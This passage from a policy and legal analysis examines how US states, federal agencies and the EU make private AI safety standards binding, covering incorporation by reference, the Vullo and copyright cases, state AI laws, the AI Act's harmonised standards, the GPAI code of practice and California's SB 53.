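Officials may be tempted to use insurers to impose requirements they could not impose themselves. The Supreme Court set a limit on this in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she met executives from Lloyd's, which had insured gun owners under some policies that broke New York law. According to the NRA, a gun rights group, Vullo offered to overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. Her department also sent letters urging insurers and banks to consider how dealing with the NRA might harm their reputations.

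The Court ruled unanimously that, if the NRA's account was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group, try to persuade insurers to avoid it, and enforce insurance law against illegal policies, but may not threaten insurers in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. The Court relied on *Bantam Books*, the 1963 case about Rhode Island's lists of objectionable books. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was still immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

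An AI developer could rely on *Vullo* if a regulator threatened insurers to make them drop the developer over its public views on AI safety. The ruling would help much less if the regulator wanted the developer to test its models before release, since releasing a model may not count as speech. The developer would have to argue that the regulator had no legal power to make the demand, and it might first need an insurer willing to testify about what the regulator had said.

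## Incorporation by reference in American law

State and local governments made the National Electrical Code binding mostly through incorporation by reference. A city names the code in an ordinance instead of reprinting its hundreds of pages, and from then on an electrician who departs from the code breaks the law. Incorporation can create a legal duty, whereas an insurer can only make refusal expensive. Legislators or officials have to decide to incorporate a standard, so someone in government is responsible for that decision. But they usually did not write the standard, and they may not control later changes to it.

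### How a federal agency does it

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 requires federal agencies to publish their general rules in the Federal Register. Outside material counts as published if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), the regulations at 1 CFR Part 51, sets out the procedure.

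An agency first publishes a proposed rule, with a preamble that summarises the outside document and explains how people can get a copy. The public then comments. The agency writes to the Director at least 20 working days before it submits the final rule, and puts a copy of the document on file. The final rule must give the document's title, date, edition and publisher, and make clear that the document is a requirement. The Director checks these formalities but does not judge the standard's quality. Once the rule takes effect, a company that fails to meet the standard is in breach of the rule.

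Part 51 sets a presumption against an agency incorporating its own publications, because the agency could otherwise keep much of the substance of its rules out of the Federal Register. But one agency may incorporate another's document. The Food and Drug Administration could, in principle, propose to incorporate NIST's AI framework for medical devices. It would then have to label the framework as a requirement, even though NIST still describes it as "intended for voluntary use".

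The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from private voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The Act's definition of technical standards includes "related management systems practices", which would seem to cover ISO/IEC 42001. Under OMB Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, a suitable standards body should be open and balanced, follow due process, allow appeals and aim for consensus. The circular binds only agencies, so a small company that lost out in an unbalanced committee could not sue under it.

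Agencies often incorporate standards by reference. A federal count in the early 2010s found about 9,500 references to outside standards in the Code of Federal Regulations, covering subjects from pipelines to hard hats.

### When the committee changes its mind

A static reference adopts one edition of a document. A dynamic reference also adopts editions that do not exist yet.

Suppose a state requires its 200 hospitals to follow a private committee's standard on AI systems that read medical scans. Under clause 7 of the 2026 edition, hospitals must test each system once a year. In this invented example, each hospital has one system and each test costs $50,000. In 2028 the committee changes "once a year" to "every three months".

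| Edition named in the statute | Legal duty after the change | Yearly cost to all 200 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| "The 2026 edition" | Test once a year | $10 million |
| "The latest edition" | Test every three months | $40 million |

Hospitals are legally bound by the new clause only if the reference is dynamic rather than static. In that case, the committee has imposed legal duties that cost $30 million a year without a vote by any legislator. It could also have relaxed the clause to one test every three years, and patients would have lost protection, again without a legislative vote.

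Part 51 allows federal agencies only static references. Approval covers one edition, and "future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included". To adopt a new edition, an agency has to publish a notice and amend its regulation.

Static references, however, go out of date. A hospital might have to keep paying for a test that the committee has abandoned because it no longer catches the faults of newer systems. *Incorporation by Reference* (Bremer, 2013) discusses several ways around this, including equivalency determinations, in which an agency accepts compliance with a newer edition in place of the one in its rule. Agencies can also keep standards in appendices or guidance.

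Congress tried a compromise for toys in 2008, when it made a voluntary safety standard from ASTM International, a private standards body, mandatory. When ASTM revises the standard, the new version becomes law after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission finds that it does not improve safety. The law can therefore keep up with ASTM's revisions, and a public body can still block bad ones.

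The case for relying on private committees rests largely on their speed and expertise. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, call private AI standards a "second-best" approach and argue that critics should compare them with real regulation, including its delays, rather than with an ideal. They accept that such standards may suffer from a democratic deficit and capture by industry. But much of their argument depends on adoption being voluntary, because companies can then try competing standards and drop the bad ones. Companies lose that ability if a statute requires them to follow a single named standard, though they keep some of it if the statute accepts any recognised framework.

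### How state AI laws use outside standards

State legislatures do not have to follow Part 51. AI laws in Texas, Montana and Colorado have all referred to the latest version of a NIST document, but with different legal effects.

| Law or bill | Legal effect of the named framework | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2025 | Part of a defence | One way of escaping liability |
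| Montana, 2025 | Operators of critical infrastructure must consider it or a similar framework | Breach of a duty, unless it uses another recognised framework or has a federal plan |
| Colorado, 2024 | Benchmark for a required risk programme, and part of a defence | Breach of the duty and loss of the defence, unless it uses a comparable framework |
| Colorado, 2026 | None | Nothing under this law |
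| Washington HB 2157 (bill) | Presumption that the company complied | An easier defence |
| New York S 1169 (bill) | Risk policies must conform to it or to a standard the attorney general names | Breach of a duty, unless it follows a designated alternative |

#### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) gives a defence to a company that complies with NIST's framework or another recognised one, but only if the company also discovers the violation through an internal review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* reads the clause the same way. A company that follows NIST's framework closely but first hears of its violation from the attorney general cannot use this defence. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes the defence more broadly, as one for companies that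 comply with a recognised framework.

A company can also escape liability without following any framework if it finds the violation through feedback or red-team testing, in which testers deliberately attack the system. Every company has 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue. The defence still has some value, because penalties for a violation that cannot be cured run from $80,000 to $200,000. But it gives a company that already tests its systems little extra reason to adopt NIST's framework.

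The Texas law names NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, a companion to the main framework, although the law covers AI systems of all kinds.

#### Montana

The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) imposes only a light duty on anyone who uses a critical AI system to control a facility such as a power plant. After deploying the system, the operator must write a reasonable risk management policy, taking into account NIST's framework, an ISO standard or another recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough, and the section sets no penalty of its own.

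According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the original bill would have required operators to be able to shut the AI system off and return the facility to human control. Legislators removed this more concrete safeguard and left only the policy. The outside standard remained in the law, but in this case it did not bring a safety requirement sooner.

The statute also cites the ISO standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", leaving off the last digit of 42001. A court would probably correct the error, but Part 51 requires federal agencies to give a title, date and edition partly to avoid this kind of doubt.

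#### Colorado

Colorado's original act relied on outside standards more than the Texas and Montana laws do. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) required companies that used high-risk AI, for example to decide on loans or jobs, to run a risk management programme. The programme had to be "reasonable considering" NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001, a comparable framework or one that the attorney general designated. What was reasonable also depended on the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. Most small companies that did not train the system on their own data were exempt.

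The act's defence had stricter wording. A company had to discover and cure its violation and be "otherwise in compliance" with NIST's framework *and* ISO/IEC 42001, or with a comparable or designated alternative. A company might therefore have met its duty by considering NIST's free text and still have needed to comply with ISO's paid standard to use the defence. The company bore the burden of proof, and it could use the defence only against the attorney general, not against private plaintiffs suing under other laws.

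Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it in May. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the 2024 act "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), names no outside AI standard and drops the risk programme and the defence. Companies must instead tell consumers when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and offer human review of a bad outcome where commercially reasonable. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

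Colorado's legislature removed the standards in a public vote, which is how a democratically accountable rule should end. But a working group, rather than legislators, did most of the drafting. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the governor set up the group in October 2025 and that the legislature adopted the group's March proposal nearly verbatim.

#### Letting an attorney general choose

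New York's S 1169 would require companies to conform to NIST's framework or to a standard that the attorney general designates, according to Fryc, who surveyed bills from the 2026 sessions. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect companies that follow outside standards from some product liability suits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers only to disclose how they use such standards.

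An attorney general can replace a bad standard faster than a legislature can, and New York's voters elect their attorney general. But the choice of standard could be worth a lot of money to companies that already hold the right certificate and to the auditors who issue it, so it matters whether the attorney general has to take comments first. Colorado's 2024 act allowed the attorney general to designate a framework "in the attorney general's discretion". The replacement law grants no such power, and it requires public notice, written comment and at least one hearing before the attorney general adopts any rule.

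### What counts as complying with advice

NIST wrote its AI framework as voluntary guidance. Its core consists of 72 statements of outcomes, one of which is that an organisation determines and documents how much risk it will tolerate. The framework does not set that level, so a reckless company could document a high tolerance and still achieve the outcome. NIST also tells users to apply the four functions that group these outcomes as best suits their needs, so a company that skipped half of the outcomes could argue that it had used the framework as NIST intended.

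Legislators have dealt with this mainly through their choice of verb. Montana's "considers" requires little more than evidence that somebody read the framework and thought about it. Texas's "substantially complies" implies a definite standard of compliance, but neither the statute nor NIST defines one. A judge would have to decide which of the 72 outcomes matter, probably with help from each side's paid experts. Until one does, lawyers and consultants will define compliance through the checklists they sell, and a cautious company will do more than the law requires.

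ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to apply because ISO wrote it as requirements that an auditor can check. But those requirements cover how a company manages its AI, not how safe the AI is, so a statute that treats certification as proof of reasonable care could protect a company that made bad decisions but documented them well.

Another problem is that the references to the latest version let NIST's revisions change the effect of state law without a vote in either legislature. NIST calls its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) a "living document" and is now revising it on instructions from the White House. When NIST publishes the new version, Montana operators who rely on NIST will have to consider it. The Texas defence will change too if NIST also revises the generative AI profile. The damage should be small, since both states also accept other recognised frameworks, but a duty to comply with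 NIST's text alone would give a President considerable influence over state law.

### Paying to read the law

NIST's documents are free, and US copyright law does not protect works of the federal government. But a company that wants to follow a private standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 has to buy it, and so do citizens who want to know what the company has promised.

Federal agencies must show that incorporated material is reasonably available, but Part 51 does not define that phrase or require free access. In 2012 the Columbia law professor Peter Strauss and others petitioned for a definition. The Office of the Federal Register asked the public about the petition, and Strauss (2012) complained in *Incorporation by Reference* that the tone of its questions made the Office look "hostile to the request". The Office's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) responded to the petition with a smaller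 change, requiring agencies to explain in the preamble how people can get the material.

Finding a document can take some work, whatever its price. The National Archives' *Incorporation by Reference in the CFR* advises readers who cannot find an agency's instructions for obtaining a document to look for a contact in the agency's regulations, Federal Register notices or website, or in the *United States Government Manual*.

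#### The copyright cases

Carl Malamud's non-profit group, Public.Resource.Org, bought standards that governments had incorporated into law and posted them online. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it for copyright infringement in 2013. Ten years later, in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that posting incorporated standards free of charge and not for profit was fair use, which is copying that copyright law permits without the owner's consent.

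Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the group was telling the public what the law is, a different purpose from ASTM's aim of producing good technical standards. The group had to copy a standard in full if the whole standard was law. The standards bodies also had not produced solid evidence of lost sales, although the group had been posting their documents for years. One reason may be that industry customers want the newest edition, while the law often refers to an old one.

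The ruling did not cover everything the group had posted. The lower court had allowed the group to post 184 of 217 documents, but not 32 whose text differed from what the government had incorporated. The appeals court also did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress* (2002), the federal appeals court that covers Texas had held that a model building code enters the public domain once a town enacts it. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court held that legislators cannot own copyright in what they write as part of their job, but private committees, not legislators, wrote these standards.

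The dispute has since moved to commercial websites. In October 2024 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to order UpCodes, which publishes building codes online, to take down ASTM standards. The judge thought UpCodes would probably win on fair use, even though it makes money from its site. ASTM appealed.

These cases would help a group that wanted to post a mandatory AI standard. They would currently help less with ISO/IEC 42001, because Montana only requires operators to consider it and accepts NIST's free text instead. European courts have ruled separately on access to standards that support EU law.

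#### The Pro Codes Act

Standards bodies say that sales of their standards pay for the staff and meetings needed to produce them, even though the experts on their committees are mostly volunteers. If sales collapsed, the bodies might charge companies more to take part, which would increase the industry influence that critics already consider excessive. Alternatively, agencies would have to write the standards themselves at public expense.

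The Pro Codes Act, a bill in Congress, would let a standards body keep its copyright in a standard after incorporation if the body makes the standard free to read online. In July 2024 the House voted 248 to 127 in favor, just short of the two-thirds majority the bill needed under a fast-track procedure. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

Opponents, including libraries and digital rights groups, reply that people need to do more with the law than read it on a screen. A journalist may want to quote a clause at length, and a blind reader may need a different format, but a read-only page run by the standards body might allow neither. Opponents also object in principle to a private owner setting the terms on which citizens read their own laws.

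The funding argument is worth taking seriously, but the evidence for it in court was thin. A government that punishes people for ignoring a private standard could also pay for a licence that makes the text free. This would cost taxpayers something, but the body that chose to make the standard binding would pay.

### Can private bodies make law?

A law that adopts future editions of a private standard raises a constitutional question, because the Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a statute if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Delegation to private bodies is more suspect, because they owe no duty to the public and may compete with the people they regulate.

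The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half of its miners, set maximum working hours for the entire industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let some companies impose rules on rivals with different interests. Similarly, an AI standards committee on which the largest developers had most of the votes could write a testing requirement that they already met but start-ups could not afford.

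Congress rewrote the coal law so that private boards proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve or change them. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied the same principle. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and a private non-profit company calculates the figures that determine how much carriers must pay into it each quarter. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. The company only advised, and the FCC kept the power to revise its figures. The FCC's supervision can be light, since the figures count as approved if it does nothing for 14 days.

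Static reference fits easily with these cases. Legislators can read the 2026 edition before they vote, and by adopting it they choose its contents. The committee has no further power over the law. With a dynamic reference, legislators approve words that nobody has written yet, and later changes take effect without a public official's approval. The toy safety law is easier to defend because the Consumer Product Safety Commission can reject each revision.

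Courts in several states have relied on their state constitutions to strike down laws that automatically adopted future versions of outside texts. Texas judges look particularly hard at laws that give power to private bodies. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the state's Supreme Court ruled against a foundation that could charge cotton growers for pest control. Among other things, the judges asked whether state officials reviewed the private body's decisions, whether the people affected had a voice in them, and whether the body had a financial interest.

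The current Texas and Montana AI laws would probably survive such a challenge. NIST is a public agency, Texas offers a defence instead of imposing a duty, and Montana asks operators only to consider a framework. A statute that required every developer to comply with the latest edition of a private standard would be much more vulnerable to one.

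## European technical standards and the code of practice for general-purpose AI

American legislators usually make a private standard binding by naming it in a law. EU legislators instead set broad requirements for a product and leave private bodies to write the technical detail. The law does not name their standard, but a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements. The EU adopted this method in 1985 and has used it for toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, extends it to AI.

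### The presumption of conformity

The Act's main technical duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets welfare benefits. Articles 9 to 15 require risk management, suitable data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, mostly without specifying how much is enough. In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the European Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that would fill in the details. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries.

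A European standard written at the Commission's request is a harmonised standard. It has no legal effect until the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Article 40 of the AI Act then creates a presumption of conformity, so regulators must assume that a system meeting the listed standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show where it falls short. A new edition needs a new listing, so the standards bodies cannot change the law's effect on their own.

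A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way. If it gets this wrong, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because of this risk, Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, expects the standards to become binding in practice. That is most likely for small companies, which cannot easily pay lawyers and engineers to defend their own method.

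If the standards bodies produce no standards, or inadequate ones, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications. These create the same presumption of conformity as the standards would, and a company that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least as good. The Commission told the EU Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

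### From Article 9 to a company's file

Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, to reduce the system's risks until the remaining ones are "acceptable". The draft standard on this duty, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. It tells providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

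A company following the draft would first write a policy for setting those criteria. It would then list the hazards of normal use and foreseeable misuse, estimate each risk and compare it with the criteria. If a risk was too high, the company would add controls and test them. After release it would keep collecting information about problems. The records of these steps make up the risk management file.

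Suppose the product shortlists job applicants, and tests show that it picks 50 percent of qualified men but only 46 percent of equally qualified women. For every 10,000 qualified women who apply, 400 fewer are shortlisted than would be at the men's rate. One company's criteria allow a gap of 5 percentage points, so it records the risk as acceptable. A competitor that allows only 2 points would have to fix the same software. Both could say they had followed the draft standard, provided they had evidence to support their limits. The first company might still be violating discrimination law, but the standard would not have settled whether the gap was acceptable.

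| Stage | Who decides | What it settles about acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | European Parliament and Council | The remaining risk must be acceptable |
| Request for a standard | Commission | The standards bodies must cover risk management |
| Draft standard | CEN and CENELEC | Providers must set objective criteria; no level given |
| Listing | Commission | Whether the finished standard matches the Act |
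| Risk management file | The provider | The actual limit, and the evidence for it |

For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, puts a CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database, without any outsider having to read the file first. Some biometric systems need an independent assessor, but the provider can avoid this by applying harmonised standards in full.

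Smuha doubts that self-assessment works, citing a comparison of toy recalls over two years. Recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, which lets toy makers certify themselves, than in the United States, which requires outside testing. Differences in how EU and US authorities find and report dangerous toys could explain part of that gap.

Smuha's other example is more troubling because it involved an outside assessor. A German assessor had certified breast implants that the French company PIP filled with industrial silicone. The assessor had audited PIP's quality management system but did not have to inspect the implants. The first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal also covers quality management systems.

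### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. They do not publish its membership, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on JTC 21 or whom colleagues had named in posts, and added a few from conference profiles. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) counted 143 people:

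| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group seems too confident in seeing no reason to suspect bias in who reports their membership online, since consultants use LinkedIn to find clients and civil servants generally don't. The sample of 143 people may also be small. The Commission put the membership at more than 200 at the time, so the sample would cover at most about 70 percent of it. *European standardization in flux*, by Hennessy and Mügge, cites a later figure of over 1,000, of which 143 would be at most about a seventh.

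The European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives a different count. It cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. The results are on a members-only platform, and the reply does not give the response rate or explain who counts as independent. The Commission also admits that it cannot see the experts' employers, because the platform shows only which national body appointed them. Neither count is reliable enough to settle who dominates the committee, but a published list of members would largely do so.

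Headcounts also don't show how the committee makes decisions. National delegations vote on the drafts, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, though a delegation must follow the position its national body has agreed.

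The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting, but these organisations cannot vote. The trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not only AI. The groups still have some influence. The small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management. The consumer group ANEC contributed to the quality standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

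In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC said anyone could comment on a finished draft through their national members. They also said they had gone beyond their usual practice by running a public website and a newsletter on inclusiveness, which had about 500 subscribers. But their rules keep working documents internal, so an outsider can read the draft without learning who proposed a clause or why the committee rejected an alternative.

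The Commission has sometimes overruled industry. According to an expert on the committee, large technology companies pushed to use ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, for the Act's quality management duty. The Commission rejected it because the standard addresses risk to the organisation using it, whereas the Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and rights. The dispute delayed work on the European standard by more than a year.

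### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The committee missed an August 2025 deadline. That October, CEN and CENELEC allowed some AI standards to skip the formal vote of national members if the enquiry, an earlier round of comments and voting, was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. If a standard skips the vote, its drafters defer comments from the enquiry to the next version. A charity could therefore point out a serious flaw in time and still see the flawed text published, unless the Commission refused to list it.

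The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026, when the risk management standard was still a draft. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, reports that EN 18286 became applicable on October 14 after the European Commission listed it. The standard supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. But the Commission's request to the standards bodies describes the presumption that a company following the standards complies with the Act as covering Articles 9 to 15. A company relying on EN 18286 would therefore need to check which duties the listing decision covers.

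By then legislators had postponed the duties themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies among the reasons for changing the Act. It moved the duties for uses such as hiring and welfare from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

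Parliament and the member states' governments approved the delay, so voters know whom to hold responsible. But the delay was needed partly because a private committee was late. Companies had a fair complaint, because without the delay they would have had to comply before anyone had told them what would satisfy a regulator. People whom these systems may wrongly reject have to wait another 12 to 16 months for the Act's protection.

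Until standards are published, companies building such systems have to decide for themselves what compliance means. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that their decisions may remain in use even after standards arrive. If an agency buys fraud-detection software while no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations, the vendor will choose a rate and document it. When something goes wrong, judges and regulators will start from that document because they have nothing else to use. The article compares this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. No published benchmark existed that could have forced officials to correct the system early.

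Courts do not have to accept a company's own definition, and Just Security acknowledges that what providers write may not survive review. The article also offers a useful test: whether a regulator can judge a company against anything other than the company's own choices. The draft risk standard would only partly pass. An inspector could find that a company had skipped a hazard or had no evidence for its criteria, but could not point to a limit in the standard that the company had exceeded. Finishing the delayed standards will therefore close only part of the gap.

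### The code of practice

The Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025. No harmonised standards existed for these models, so the Act provided for a code of practice as an interim measure.

The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the code and appointed independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Model developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend, which gave them better access than their critics had. But the chairs controlled the writing, so Corporate Europe Observatory overstated the developers' part in it when it predicted in January 2025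 that they would do most of the work.

The chairs finished the code in about nine months, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models broadly. The third, on safety and security, is for the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A developer that signs this chapter must write a safety framework, assess severe risks before release, send the AI Office a report on the model and report serious incidents. As under the draft risk standard, the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them.

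More than two dozen companies signed the code at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with their legal duties, although signing does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories kept their commitments, and it must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that refuses to sign has to show by other means that it meets the same duties, and the Commission warned that such a company might receive more requests for information. Refusing is still a real option for a large company such as Meta, which can handle the extra work.

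The AI Office had promised to treat signatories that fell short during the code's first year as acting in good faith. The consequences of falling short may have become more serious on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer under investigation for a serious risk offers safety measures, the Commission can also make those measures binding by a formal decision. The Digital Omnibus provides for similar binding commitments when the AI Office investigates AI systems under its supervision, including many that developers build on their own models.

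The Commission could give the code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act. Experts from the member states would vote on the act, but Parliament would not. The AI Act does not specify what general validity would mean for a company that had refused to sign the code. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, according to Digital Policy Alert to obtain the Commission's reasoning on whether to grant general validity. If general validity bound companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, an optional way to comply would become a legal duty without a parliamentary vote on its contents.

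### What the EU courts have decided

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14, 2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a listed harmonised standard because such a standard is part of EU law. The Court relied partly on the Commission's role in requesting, monitoring and listing standards. The case began when a Dublin builder sued its supplier over crushed rock that had swelled under the floors of a youth centre and cracked the building. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such material. The Court of Justice held that the standard did not determine the outcome of the contract claim.

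Once the Commission has listed EN 18286 under the AI Act, a national judge who is unsure what a clause in it means can therefore ask the Court of Justice, so the standards bodies do not have the final say on its meaning.

If a standard is part of the law, people should be able to read it. Public.Resource.Org, the group that fought the American copyright cases, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for four standards on toys and on nickel released by consumer goods. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P, 2024), the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure. The European Commission (2024) acknowledged the ruling that October in a decision listing standards for medical devices.

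The ruling gives people a right to request a listed standard, but it neither requires anyone to post the text online nor abolishes copyright in standards. Shops still sell EN 18286, as the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows. Now that the Commission has listed it, a person rejected by a hiring system should be able to get a free copy from the Commission. The Commission maintains that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, which would mean that people gain a right of access only after the chance to change the text has passed.

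ISO and the IEC have since sued the Commission in the EU's General Court over the release of standards that contain their text. The case matters for AI because the two bodies' work overlaps heavily with JTC 21's. In an earlier case, decided in 2022, the Court of Justice considered ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions that an EU directive named but the Official Journal had never printed. It held that the methods could bind manufacturers with access to them, but not the general public.

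Challenging a standard's content is harder. Parliament or a member state can file a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the listing. Germany objected to standards for construction products, including sports floors, sued when the Commission would not act, and lost its final appeal in 2020. A private person would usually struggle even to bring a direct challenge, because EU law lets individuals sue over general measures only in narrow circumstances.

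Corporate Europe Observatory instead complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission had not made the drafting of AI standards transparent or balanced. According to the Ombudsman's case record, published with the European Commission (2026) reply, the inquiry ended on November 25, 2026 with no finding of maladministration. That clears the Commission's conduct, but the Ombudsman has no authority over private standards bodies.

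### Who decides how much risk to rights is acceptable

Critics say that the EU has left moral judgements to engineers. Smuha points out that scientists can measure the harm from a chemical, but lawyers judge an interference with a right in context, by asking whether it was justified in a democratic society. Engineers are seldom trained to make that judgement, and CEN-CENELEC's rules call for objectively verifiable requirements and test methods. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation accepts that private bodies can usefully settle technical details, but told Corporate Europe Observatory that "you can't give [decisions about] fundamental rights to private organisations".

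The Commission replies that elected legislators set the requirements and that it decides whether a standard meets them. It has seven officials observing JTC 21, and in February 2025 it assigned about a dozen to review every draft. Its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that this control can change the result. But the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content if the text satisfies the law. Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the EU has strong tools for influencing standards bodies, but that using them could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation.

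Parliament required risk to be acceptable without saying how much risk that is, and JTC 21's draft on risk management tells each provider to choose. The company selling the system would therefore make the hardest judgement about rights, though a regulator or court could later challenge it. Both sides are wrong about who makes this decision. Adding human rights lawyers to JTC 21 would help only if they persuaded the committee to set limits, or at least to rule out some levels of risk.

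The Commission could press for that when it reviews the finished standard. Under its checklist for assessing standards, the wording should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. If the final text still lets two companies set very different limits for the same harm, the Commission will have to decide whether those choices are arbitrary. It could refuse to list the standard, or it could write its own common specifications.

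## Laws and courts that hold companies to their own safety policies

Like the EU's draft risk standard, California's law on the most capable AI models leaves the hardest choices to the company. Developers had been publishing safety policies voluntarily, and in 2025 the state's legislature required the largest developers to publish one and follow it. Courts can also hold companies to voluntary standards and promises without such a statute. A jury may treat a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care, and a judge may treat a false safety promise as deception.

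### California's SB 53

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, submit to annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut them down (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). State bills then moved away from liability and towards transparency, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the governor, recommended "trust but verify". The state Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

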